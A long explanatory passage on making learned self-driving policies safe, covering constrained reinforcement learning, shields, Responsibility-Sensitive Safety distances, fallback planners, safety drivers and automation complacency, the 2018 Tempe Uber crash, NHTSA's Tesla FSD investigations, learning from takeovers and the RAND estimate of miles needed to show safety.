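Yang and colleagues list road tests or real-vehicle trials for three post-training methods: HDP, DriveAnchor and RAD-2, a successor to RAD. They warn that the results are hard to compare because the vehicles, sensors, situations and measures all differ. Most university groups can't run such tests, which require a suitable car, safety drivers and permits.

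A policy driving a real car also has to compute its plan in time, whereas a simulator can pause until the plan is ready. Yang and colleagues note that many papers don't report how long their policies take to compute a plan, even though researchers could measure this without a car. Alpamayo-R1, a policy that reasons in words before acting, takes 99 milliseconds from input to output, in which time a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres. A slower policy could have an excellent collision record in a simulator that pauses, yet brake too late on the road for the pedestrian beside the van.

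The most informative road test of post-training would compare the policy before and after the extra training, using the same car on the same routes. Collisions would be too rare to compare in a trial of ordinary size, so the researchers would have to compare hard braking, close passes and takeovers. They would also need to report how quickly the car progressed along its routes, because the newer version might have fewer of these events only because it had become more hesitant.

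## Setting hard limits around a learned driver

Engineers can forbid certain outcomes or actions instead of assigning a penalty to crashes. They can train the policy under a limit on the average harm it causes, let a program called a shield replace its unsafe actions, or check its plans against fixed rules and switch to a simple backup planner when a plan fails. The guarantees these methods provide depend on assumptions about brakes, sensors and other people.

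### A limit on average harm

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm out of the reward and counts it separately as a cost, for example 1 for each collision. Training looks for the policy that

maximises J(π) while keeping J_C(π) ≤ d

J_C(π) is the expected discounted cost, calculated the same way as the reward J(π), and *d* is a limit the designer sets. The designer now decides how many collisions to accept instead of how many kilometres of progress a collision is worth.

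Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted the limit to hold during training as well as afterwards. Their algorithm changes the policy in small steps. At each step, it looks for the change that most improves the reward while keeping the estimated cost below *d*. But as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, nobody can calculate a new policy's cost exactly from drives by the old one, so a step can overshoot the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove that after any one update

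J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ caps how far the policy can move in one update, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, from letting the new policy choose a single action.

This guarantee can be very weak. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε. If a collision ends the run, the expected cost can never exceed 1, but an ε of 0.001 allows an excess of 1.4, so the bound would permit a crash on every run. The bound describes the worst case, and the algorithm did keep simulated walking robots within their limits. But the practical version only approximates the step that the proof covers. It also estimates the cost from samples, and if these rarely contain a crash, a policy that breaks the limit will usually appear to meet it.

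A policy can meet the limit and still be dangerous in a rare situation. Suppose the limit is one collision per 1,000 trips, and a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 2,000 trips. A policy that hits every one of these pedestrians but has no other collisions causes half the permitted number. The mathematical formulation allows several limits, so a designer could set a separate one for these collisions, but only after anticipating the situation.

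### Shields that replace unsafe actions

A shield checks individual actions rather than averages. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield in advance from a formal logic rule about what must never happen and a simplified model of how the surroundings can respond to each action.

The computation treats driving as a game against the surroundings. It finds every state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, whatever the surroundings do, and the shield permits only actions that keep the car within that set. The shield therefore has to intervene early. For example, a car heading for a cliff at 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so the shield has to intervene while the edge is still more than 50 metres away.

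A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace only unsafe choices. Either way, the policy never breaks the rule, even at the start of training when it acts almost at random. This guarantee holds only while the surroundings behave in ways the model allows for, so it no longer applies if, for example, a pedestrian does something the model rules out.

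Alshiekh and colleagues tested the method on a toy car circling a block on a 480-by-480-pixel screen. The shielded car never hit a wall and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing when the experiment ended. Walls are easy to model because they don't move, but *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that designers seldom know how the real surroundings will respond. It proposes learning a range of possible responses from samples and building the shield for the worst of them. Such a shield is safe with high confidence rather than certainty, and it requires collecting the samples first.

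Developers can't simply remove the shield after training. If it corrects every unsafe choice without a penalty and the policy receives the reward for the corrected action, training does not discourage unsafe choices. Penalizing them helps but does not guarantee that they disappear. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), which is not about driving, notes that a policy running without its filter also reaches situations that were missing from the filtered training data, which is another case of covariate shift.

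A University of Waterloo thesis, *Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, uses a supervising program that slightly adjusts unsafe throttle and brake commands instead of overriding them. The program also penalises the policy for each adjustment during training, so the policy should learn to anticipate danger and need fewer corrections.

### How far to stay behind the car in front

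A shield for traffic needs a definition of when following another car becomes dangerous. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) provides one as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology. RSS translates the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas, starting from five rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way if others don't give it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

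The following distance is based on a worst case. The front car brakes as hard as the designer thinks plausible. The rear car accelerates during its response time, then brakes only at a rate it can be sure of achieving. For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more, while the front car brakes at 8 or less.

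- During the response time, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
- It then needs 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.1 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

The gap has to cover the difference, 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once the rear car is the faster of the two, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. In symbols, the distance is

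d_min = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are vᵣ and v_f, ρ is the response time, *a* the possible acceleration, *b* the rear car's minimum braking and *B* the front car's maximum braking.

Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* compares the formula with the two-second rule taught to human drivers. At 20 metres per second (45 mph), the rule gives a gap of 40 metres, almost the same as the formula. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), the rule gives 60 metres and the formula gives 79.

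Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the settings can differ on wet or icy roads, but give no values. If rain reduces both braking figures by a quarter, to 3 and 6, the distance grows to 50.4 metres. If the front car has better tyres and can still brake at 8, the distance grows to 58.8 metres. Even in the milder case, a car that fails to detect the rain and keeps its dry-road gap of 40.4 metres hits the front car at about 17 mph if the front car brakes fully and the worst-case assumptions about the rear car hold.

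When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has to limit its acceleration during the response time and then brake at the agreed rate until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors prove by induction that a car following this procedure never rear-ends the car in front. Each dangerous period starts with a gap just large enough for the procedure to work and ends with the car safe or stopped. The proof assumes that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than expected. The rule applies to any planner, learned or not, but it protects during training only if it is active then.

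An engineer at a car-parts company found a small error in the first published derivation, and Braun (2018) corrected it in *Minimum safe distance*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used a theorem prover to check that cars following the rule don't collide lengthwise, and translated the verified model into code in a way that preserves the proof.

The basic formula also doesn't cover a front car that swerves around an obstacle, as happened before the fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio. Under the dry-road settings, the rear car needs 65.4 metres to stop, so a 40.4-metre gap may not be enough when a stationary vehicle suddenly comes into view. *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving* derives distances for cars that may swerve as well as brake.

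### A learned planner with a backup

A fallback planner checks a whole planned path, usually several seconds long. It can be added to a finished policy, so it normally offers no protection during training. According to Hu, Chang and Wang, developers of real vehicles often let a learned system choose only the manoeuvre and leave the detailed path to conventional software as a safeguard.

In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) at Toyota's Woven Planet gave the learned part more freedom. They trained a network on 300 hours of human driving to plan the car's path. A rule-based layer then checks that the car can physically follow the path, and that the path obeys traffic law and doesn't come too close to where other road users are likely to be. If the path fails, the layer generates simple alternatives that keep to the lane, including an emergency stop. Of those that pass the checks,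 it picks the one closest to the network's plan.

The researchers compared the planner with and without this layer on recorded scenes in a closed-loop simulator.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Learned planner alone | With the fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving too passively | 213.9 | 277.0 |

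A 95% drop in collisions is impressive for such simple rules. There is still one collision every 217 miles, though this counts passing within 5 cm of something as a collision. The fallback layer also kept collisions close to zero when the researchers trained the network on far less data. Without that layer, training on more recordings reduced collisions only slowly.

Several of the network's faults came from its training. For example, it underestimated the size of large vehicles and cut corners. It also sometimes failed to yield to oncoming cars near traffic lights. Vitelli and colleagues blame this on the artificially shifted positions they had added to the training data to counter covariate shift, another problem with imitation learning.

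The layer missed some dangers. In one simulated case, the car was driving close to the centre line when an oncoming vehicle abruptly changed speed, and the backup path left too little room between them. The rules did not limit how close the car could get to the line and did not fully allow for errors in predicting what the other vehicle would do.

Vitelli and colleagues also tested the system on more than 150 miles of driving in San Francisco, with safety drivers on board. The fallback layer was in control 7.9% of the time. The trial showed that the combination could handle city traffic, but it was too short to confirm the safety gain, because at the simulated rate 150 miles would produce less than one collision on average.

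Newer results are more mixed. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) left a learned planner, VAD, unchanged and added software that adjusts its path, rejects versions that come too close to other road users, and follows the middle of the route if none passes. On 220 simulated routes, collisions fell 17%, from 117 to 97. The car also completed an average of 71.5% of each route, up from 55.7%, so collisions per distance driven probably fell by about a third. The researchers acknowledge that their check relies on VAD's predictions of what other road users will do. A path that hits a cyclist can therefore pass the check if VAD wrongly predicts that the cyclist will stop.

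*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) tests a filter on an existing controller at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. In 100 test cases for each traffic level, the controller alone collided in 4 cases with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five. The filter prevented all of these collisions, but sometimes intervened when there would have been no crash. No collisions in 100 cases is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

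### When caution stops the car from merging

SafetyNet drove too passively nearly 30% more often with its fallback layer, but Vitelli and colleagues accept this because the layer reduced collisions. Hu and his co-authors faced a similar tradeoff with their safety check, which considers only the most likely movement of each road user. When they tried requiring a safe distance from every movement with a probability of at least 10%, the share of cases with no acceptable path rose from 11.2% to 22.6%, so they kept the weaker check.

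Merging has the same problem. If a car entering a lane at 20 metres per second needs 40.4 metres both in front and behind, it has to find a gap of about 86 metres, including its own length. At that speed, 86 metres is more than four seconds of travel, and on a busy road the car could wait a long time for a gap that size.

Proponents of RSS have a good answer to part of this objection. They reject the rule that a careful driver must never make anyone else slow down, because following it would block traffic. They also point out that a computer can respond faster and brake more effectively than most people, which justifies less cautious settings. In the worked example, raising the car's own guaranteed braking from 4 to 6 metres per second squared shortens the gap in front from 40.4 to 22 metres. But it doesn't shorten the gap behind, where a human has to brake.

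Better information can also reduce unnecessary caution. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) tested filters on a simulated task unrelated to driving. Two of them blocked so many safe actions that the planner failed to reach most of its goals. With another filter, which had its own network for recognising danger, the planner avoided most contacts and reached as many goals as it did unfiltered. However, more runs ended in contact with a wall with this filter than with the others.

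### When braking causes the crash

A car that brakes hard for a false alarm can be hit from behind. At 20 metres per second, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 30 metres before braking. If she was 20 metres behind and both cars brake equally hard, she hits the car in front. Uber designed the test software it used in 2018 to delay emergency braking because of concern about false alarms, but the delay could make the car brake too late for a real hazard.

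SafetyNet's results suggest that a safety layer doesn't have to brake abruptly, since uncomfortable braking fell by 92%. The layer rejects jerky plans, and the learned planner probably caused many of the hard stops itself. But the simulated cars behind slowed down to avoid collisions, so the test was unlikely to reveal rear-end crashes caused by braking.

RSS also demands less braking than it might seem to. If another car cuts in 25 metres ahead at the same speed, the settings in the worked example require only about two-thirds of a second of braking, which slows the car by about 6 mph. *Vision Zero* (2019), also from Mobileye, adapts the safe distance to a different braking pattern, meant for preventive braking in cars driven by people, and argues that the original guarantees still hold. If a human driver hits the braking car from behind, RSS will normally hold that driver responsible, but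 the crash can still cause harm.

### People the sensors miss

A shield or fallback planner can act only on what the sensors and perception software report. A rule against driving over people would not have helped in the Cruise crash, because the software was wrong about the woman's position.

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors reply that sensing errors can be made extremely rare if at least two independent systems look for every object. If each system misses something dangerous once in about 32,000 hours, both will miss something in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. This estimate holds only if the failures are independent, but heavy rain can degrade cameras and lidar together, and a parked van can hide a pedestrian from both.

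RSS applies its rule about limited visibility to hidden people. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared can stop within 20 metres only if it is doing 24 mph or less, so it should slow down from 30 mph before it reaches the van. If it had to allow for someone stepping out two metres ahead, it could do only about 5 mph on every street with parked cars. The designer has to choose an assumption between these two, and the guarantee doesn't cover pedestrians who break it. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors want regulators to help set such values, because they determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about other people.

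## Testing and learning on public roads under human supervision

A car being tested on public roads has a person at the wheel as a backup for when the sensors miss someone and the safety rules don't cover the situation. This supervisor watches the road and the car, and has to spot a mistake before it becomes dangerous and take control in time. Developers also learn from each takeover, because it marks a moment when the supervisor thought the policy was going wrong. Safety and learning both depend on the supervisor paying attention, which gets harder as the car improves.

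### Learning from a safety driver on an empty road

Reinforcement learning can run on a real car if the car is slow and nobody else is around. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car weighing 500 kg, to follow its lane along 250 metres of private road. The policy started with random parameters. It used the image from one camera and the car's speed and steering angle to compute a new steering angle and a target speed.

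The reward at each step was the car's forward speed. A run ended when the safety driver intervened or the car exceeded 10 km/h. Speed added up over time is distance, so the policy received more reward the further the car went before the driver intervened. This reward could be calculated without measuring the lane's position.

The algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), trains a critic alongside the policy, as BC-SAC does. Training pushes the critic's estimate Q of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* towards

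Q(s, a) = r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

Here *s′* is the next state and π(s′) is the action the policy would take there. If the run has ended, the last term is zero, so a takeover lowers the estimated value of whatever the car did just before. Kendall and colleagues set γ at 0.9. If the policy acts ten times a second, a reward has 35% of its full weight after one second and 12% after two. Later rewards therefore count for little, but this is enough to keep a slow car in its lane.

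The program explored by adding random noise to the policy's steering and speed. More noise produced more varied experience but made the car harder for the safety driver to anticipate, so the researchers had to balance the two.

| Policy | Training runs | Training distance | Training time | Takeovers on the 250 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | none | none | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | none | 11 |
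| Reinforcement learning from raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 minutes | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 minutes | 0 |

In the last row, an extra network compressed each image into a short list of numbers before the policy used it. The 11 runs averaged 18 metres each, which at 10 km/h amounts to about 70 seconds of driving in total. Much of the rest of the 15 minutes went on updating the networks, which took about 25 seconds after each run, and on putting the car back in its lane. The 15 minutes don't include the time the team spent beforehand tuning the algorithm's settings in a simulator.

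The experiment by Kendall and colleagues gives little support for their view that the approach is general enough to scale to harder driving with more data, more vehicles and larger models. When other drivers wanted to use the road, the team stopped the run and restored the policy to its state before that run, so the policy learned nothing about traffic. The low speed also made the safety driver's job easy. In a one-second reaction time, a car travels 2.8 metres at 10 km/h, compared with 13.4 metres at 30 mph.

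The researchers acknowledge that the training signal weakens as the policy improves. The Twizy drove about 200 metres in its 11 training runs. A policy that needs a takeover once every 1,000 km would have to drive 11,000 km to collect 11 takeovers. The reward also does not depend on the destination, so a policy could get more reward by avoiding difficult turns.

In traffic, this reward would have two further faults. A takeover to avoid a kerb would end the run in the same way as one to avoid a child. And if the safety driver did not notice that the car had passed a cyclist too closely, the policy would still receive its full reward. An inattentive safety driver would therefore leave people unprotected and also reinforce dangerous driving.

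### Why attention fails when takeovers are rare

The Twizy's safety driver had a reason to intervene every few seconds, which makes it easy to stay alert. A supervisor in a much better car may have no reason to intervene for hours. People who watch a reliable machine tend to relax and look elsewhere, which accident investigators call automation complacency.

If supervisors miss more errors as the software improves, they can cancel out the improvement. Suppose a system needs a takeover every 100 miles, and its supervisor misses one in 1,000 of them. A dangerous error then goes uncorrected once every 100,000 miles. Developers make the system ten times better, so that it needs a takeover every 1,000 miles, but the supervisor now misses one in 50. An error then goes uncorrected every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before. These figures are invented, and real supervisors may not get worse this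 quickly. But a developer who reports only how rarely the car needs help leaves out how often supervisors miss errors, which is also needed to calculate the risk.

Even an attentive supervisor has very little time to judge whether the car has failed to brake. Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian at 30 mph. If it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 30 metres to stop. If the supervisor takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 26 metres. That leaves less than 4 metres, or about 0.3 seconds, between the point where the car should have started to brake and the last point where the supervisor can begin to react and still prevent the collision. Supervisors therefore have to intervene before they can be sure the car won't brake, so they may sometimes correct a car that was about to brake anyway.

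### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's own experimental driving system. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an established test route. The road was dry and had street lighting.

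The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph and more than 100 metres away. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that the system changed its classification of her several times. The table combines the NTSB's times with details of the last 1.5 seconds from Smart Cities Dive and from *Blind Spot*, a short account of the crash on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI.

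| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | Its label for her changes repeatedly, including between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 1.5 | She is partly in the car's lane; the system treats her as a stationary obstacle and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The system has relabelled her as a moving bicycle and recognises that a collision is imminent |
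| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| About 0.2 | The system alerts the operator that it is slowing down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed its label for the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a newly detected object. Without those positions, it could not tell which way she was walking, so it planned as if she were standing still, even though it had observed her for more than four seconds.

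The car did not brake hard once it detected the emergency. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and relied on the operator to brake. The system gave its alert about a second after it detected the danger. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before the impact, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 20 mph, with about a quarter of the energy of the actual impact. The NTSB found that this part of the design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

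The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had switched both off while its system was driving. Uber officials said that the factory braking was incompatible with their system at the time, according to Streetsblog USA. The NTSB objected that Uber removed this layer of protection without fully replacing it. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo functions available during automated driving, so the incompatibility was not permanent.

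That left the operator as the last protection, and she was looking down towards her phone, which she had put near the bottom of the centre console. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. At 45 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard needs about 59 metres to stop, so she could have noticed Herzberg more than two seconds after the system did and still stopped in time.

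The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It called her long look away "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had failed to recognise or guard against this risk. Uber also assessed safety risks inadequately and supervised its operators poorly. Fortune (2019) reports that the unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, and that Uber had gone from two people per car to one less than five months before the crash. A second person might have watched the road, or at least noticed the phone. The board also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

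Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is reassuring about that crash, but it is weak evidence that the software would prevent a different one, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong.

The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash identifies faults in object classification, path prediction, the braking design, the operator's attention and the company's management. It does not describe a failure of reinforcement learning, so Tempe is not an example of an agent learning by trial and error among pedestrians. The crash does show that a company can't make an immature system safe simply by putting someone in the driver's seat.

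### When customers are the supervisors

Uber could have trained its operators, watched the recordings from its cabin cameras and put a second person in the car. Owners of Level 2 cars usually supervise alone, in their own time, and have paid for a feature that is supposed to make driving less tiring. Elon Musk said in December 2026 that Tesla had 1.7 million paying customers for FSD (Supervised), according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

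NHTSA has opened two defect investigations that bear on whether this kind of supervision works. One concerns crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD relies entirely on cameras and includes software that should detect when visibility is too poor for them and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. NHTSA learned of further crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers, and in each of these FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

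Tesla began working on an update to the warning software on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led the company to report too few crashes. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, a separate inquiry concerns delays in Tesla's crash reports.

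On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the visibility investigation to an engineering analysis, which now covers an estimated 3.2 million cars. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* says the upgrade means the agency has enough information to suggest a safety problem may be real and significant. The upgrade can lead to a recall, but it isn't a finding that the cars are defective.

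NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions on July 2, 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for intervening. This problem differs from phone distraction because even a driver watching the road can see fog but not how well the cameras are working in it, so she depends on the car to alert her. The agency asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also asked which hand positions and activities are acceptable while FSD is driving.

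Many of the questions concern what Tesla leads its customers to believe. NHTSA listed 15 public statements and asked whether each was accurate. In one, a customer asked whether he could text while using FSD, and Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". In another, Musk shared a video of a driver making espresso and talking about taking a nap. The agency also requested monthly mileage for each driving mode, which it would need to calculate crash rates. Tesla's reply was due on August 12.

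The other investigation concerns traffic violations. When it began in October 2025, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) listed 58 reports, 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but no deaths. Most of the reports describe cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since acted to correct the problem.

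NHTSA is asking whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that the driver can't supervise it. In some of the red-light incidents, the car apparently stopped correctly and then set off while the light was still red. A driver who has just watched the car stop has little reason to expect this, and if it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it is 5 metres into the intersection in a little over two seconds. In December 2025, the agency asked Tesla to assess for each crash whether an attentive driver could have intervened (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). By then it had 62 complaints and 14 company crash reports. It later gave Tesla until April 13, 2026, to finish part of its answer (NHTSA, 2026). If an attentive driver could not have intervened in many of these crashes, stricter monitoring of drivers will not prevent them.

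Individual crashes need careful reading because the driver may have been in control. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. NHTSA opened a special crash investigation, one of nearly 50 involving Teslas since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The NTSB then found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* calls the system Autopilot, while Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, calls it Full Self-Driving.

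In October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD switched on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) stresses that nobody had independently confirmed that FSD was active. If his account is right, both the driving system and the camera meant to detect a sleeping driver failed. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) used federal filings to report further deaths, but redactions limit what outsiders can learn from such records.

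In its notes for version 15, reprinted by Teslarati, Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions and says driver monitoring is now less strict in the higher-speed driving styles. Even if that figure is right, the gain would be canceled out if drivers missed 25 times as large a share of the remaining dangers. Tesla would need to publish both how often drivers have to react and how quickly they do so before anyone could tell whether car and driver together have become safer.

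### Why takeovers make misleading lessons

Takeover recordings are appealing as training data because they show a human correcting the policy's own mistakes, much as in DAgger. But many of the corrections come too late or weren't needed, because the human has so little time to intervene.

Suppose a car at 30 mph is 40 metres from a pedestrian. It keeps going for 1.5 seconds before the driver takes over, brakes at 7 metres per second squared and stops 7 metres short of the pedestrian. A policy that copies the whole recording learns to keep going for 1.5 seconds and then brake hard. If the car was about to brake gently and the driver took over because they got nervous, the policy may learn to brake hard when it doesn't need to.

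In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for both problems. One of the researchers gives an e-mail address at the Chinese car maker Changan. Their data came from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, supervised by ordinary drivers or safety testers. Each takeover triggered a recording that ran from 30 seconds before it to 30 seconds after. Filtering left 11,162 recordings. Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the original takeovers, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. A car that misses a turn may annoy its driver without endangering anyone, so the number of takeovers is a poor measure of danger.

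The deployed policy proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds and follows the one it rates highest. For each moment before a takeover, the researchers built a larger set of candidates, starting with the driver's correction moved earlier by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds. In the example with the pedestrian, moving it one second earlier makes the car stop about 20 metres short instead of 7, but the braking is just as harsh because the shifted path keeps the recorded motion. Some shifted paths left the road, since a turn that was right at one point can be wrong a few metres earlier. The researchers therefore included the policy's own 32 paths and three randomly altered versions of each.

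A separate network, the scorer, learned to rank the candidates. In ordinary driving, it learned to favour the path closest to what the car actually did. In the six seconds before a takeover, that lesson counted for only a tenth as much, and the researchers added a loss that marks down the recorded path:

L = log(1 + e^(s_recorded − s_others))

Here s_recorded is the score of the recorded path and s_others is a kind of average score for the alternatives. The loss is 2.13 when the recorded path scores two points above the alternatives, 0.69 when they are level and 0.13 when it scores two points below. Training therefore lowers the recorded path's score relative to the alternatives, because a path that led to a takeover was probably worse than they were. Nobody has to say which alternative was best.

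In the final step, the researchers retrained the part of the policy that plans and selects paths. They replaced the recorded path with the one the scorer rated highest, but only in the six seconds before a takeover and only if the new path scored at least 0.1 points higher. They replaced the path in about a third of the examples in that window.

The closed-loop tests used scenes rebuilt from takeovers that had been kept out of training. The deployed policy succeeded in 70.87% of 587 scenes. Copying the human corrections raised this to 75.30%, and moving the corrections earlier and ranking the candidates raised it to 81.60%. The table shows the number of successes for each type of scene, calculated from the percentages.

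| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed policy | After copying corrections | After shifting and ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
| Passing an obstacle with traffic oncoming | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 | 442 | 479 |

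Copying helped most in left turns, where it added ten successes in 47 scenes. When other cars cut in, it did slightly worse, with five fewer successes in 245 scenes. This may be because drivers tend to brake late for these cars, or it may be chance. In one pedestrian scene, the deployed policy braked at only about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian. The retrained policy braked earlier, at about 3.8 metres per second squared, and stopped in time.

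Further tests support the idea that timing matters, though the pattern is odd. The policy succeeded in 75.25% of scenes when corrections were moved by at most 0.5 seconds, and in 75.93% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds. Adding shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised the rate to 81.48%. Drivers may have been about two seconds late, but Ren and colleagues give no margins of error, and part of the sudden jump could be luck. Replacing recorded paths much more freely lowered the success rate by about two percentage points, so replacing fewer of them helped a little.

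These results all come from simulation, and the other traffic ran on log replay, which can produce false rear-end collisions and hide how drivers would react to being cut off. The checks named in the paper cover collisions and invalid paths, so a hesitant car could pass them. The test also contains only difficult scenes, so the remaining 18% failure rate does not directly measure performance in ordinary driving. A road trial would have to show that supervisors take over less often because the car drives better, not because they trust it more.

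The method also has the same fault as the Twizy's reward. When the driver doesn't take over within six seconds, the training treats the car's driving as an example to copy. If the driver was asleep, or looking at a phone while the car squeezed past a cyclist, that stretch of driving enters the data as good driving. Developers could reduce the problem by using the cabin camera to find stretches where the driver wasn't watching and leaving them out of the training data.

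## Judging whether the car may drive without a human

A developer that removes the human supervisor loses the person who corrected the car's mistakes and the takeovers that revealed them. It then needs other evidence that the car does no more harm than the drivers it replaces. The obvious evidence is a long driving record, but the record has to be enormous to show that the car causes no more deaths.

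### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated the distance for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They started from the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. For a car exactly as deadly as human drivers, they wanted this chance to be no more than 5%, so that such a car would rarely pass the test by luck. That gives

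n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so by the same formula the cars would need to drive only about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

If one death occurs, meeting the same 5% standard takes about 435 million miles, and with two deaths it takes about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release.

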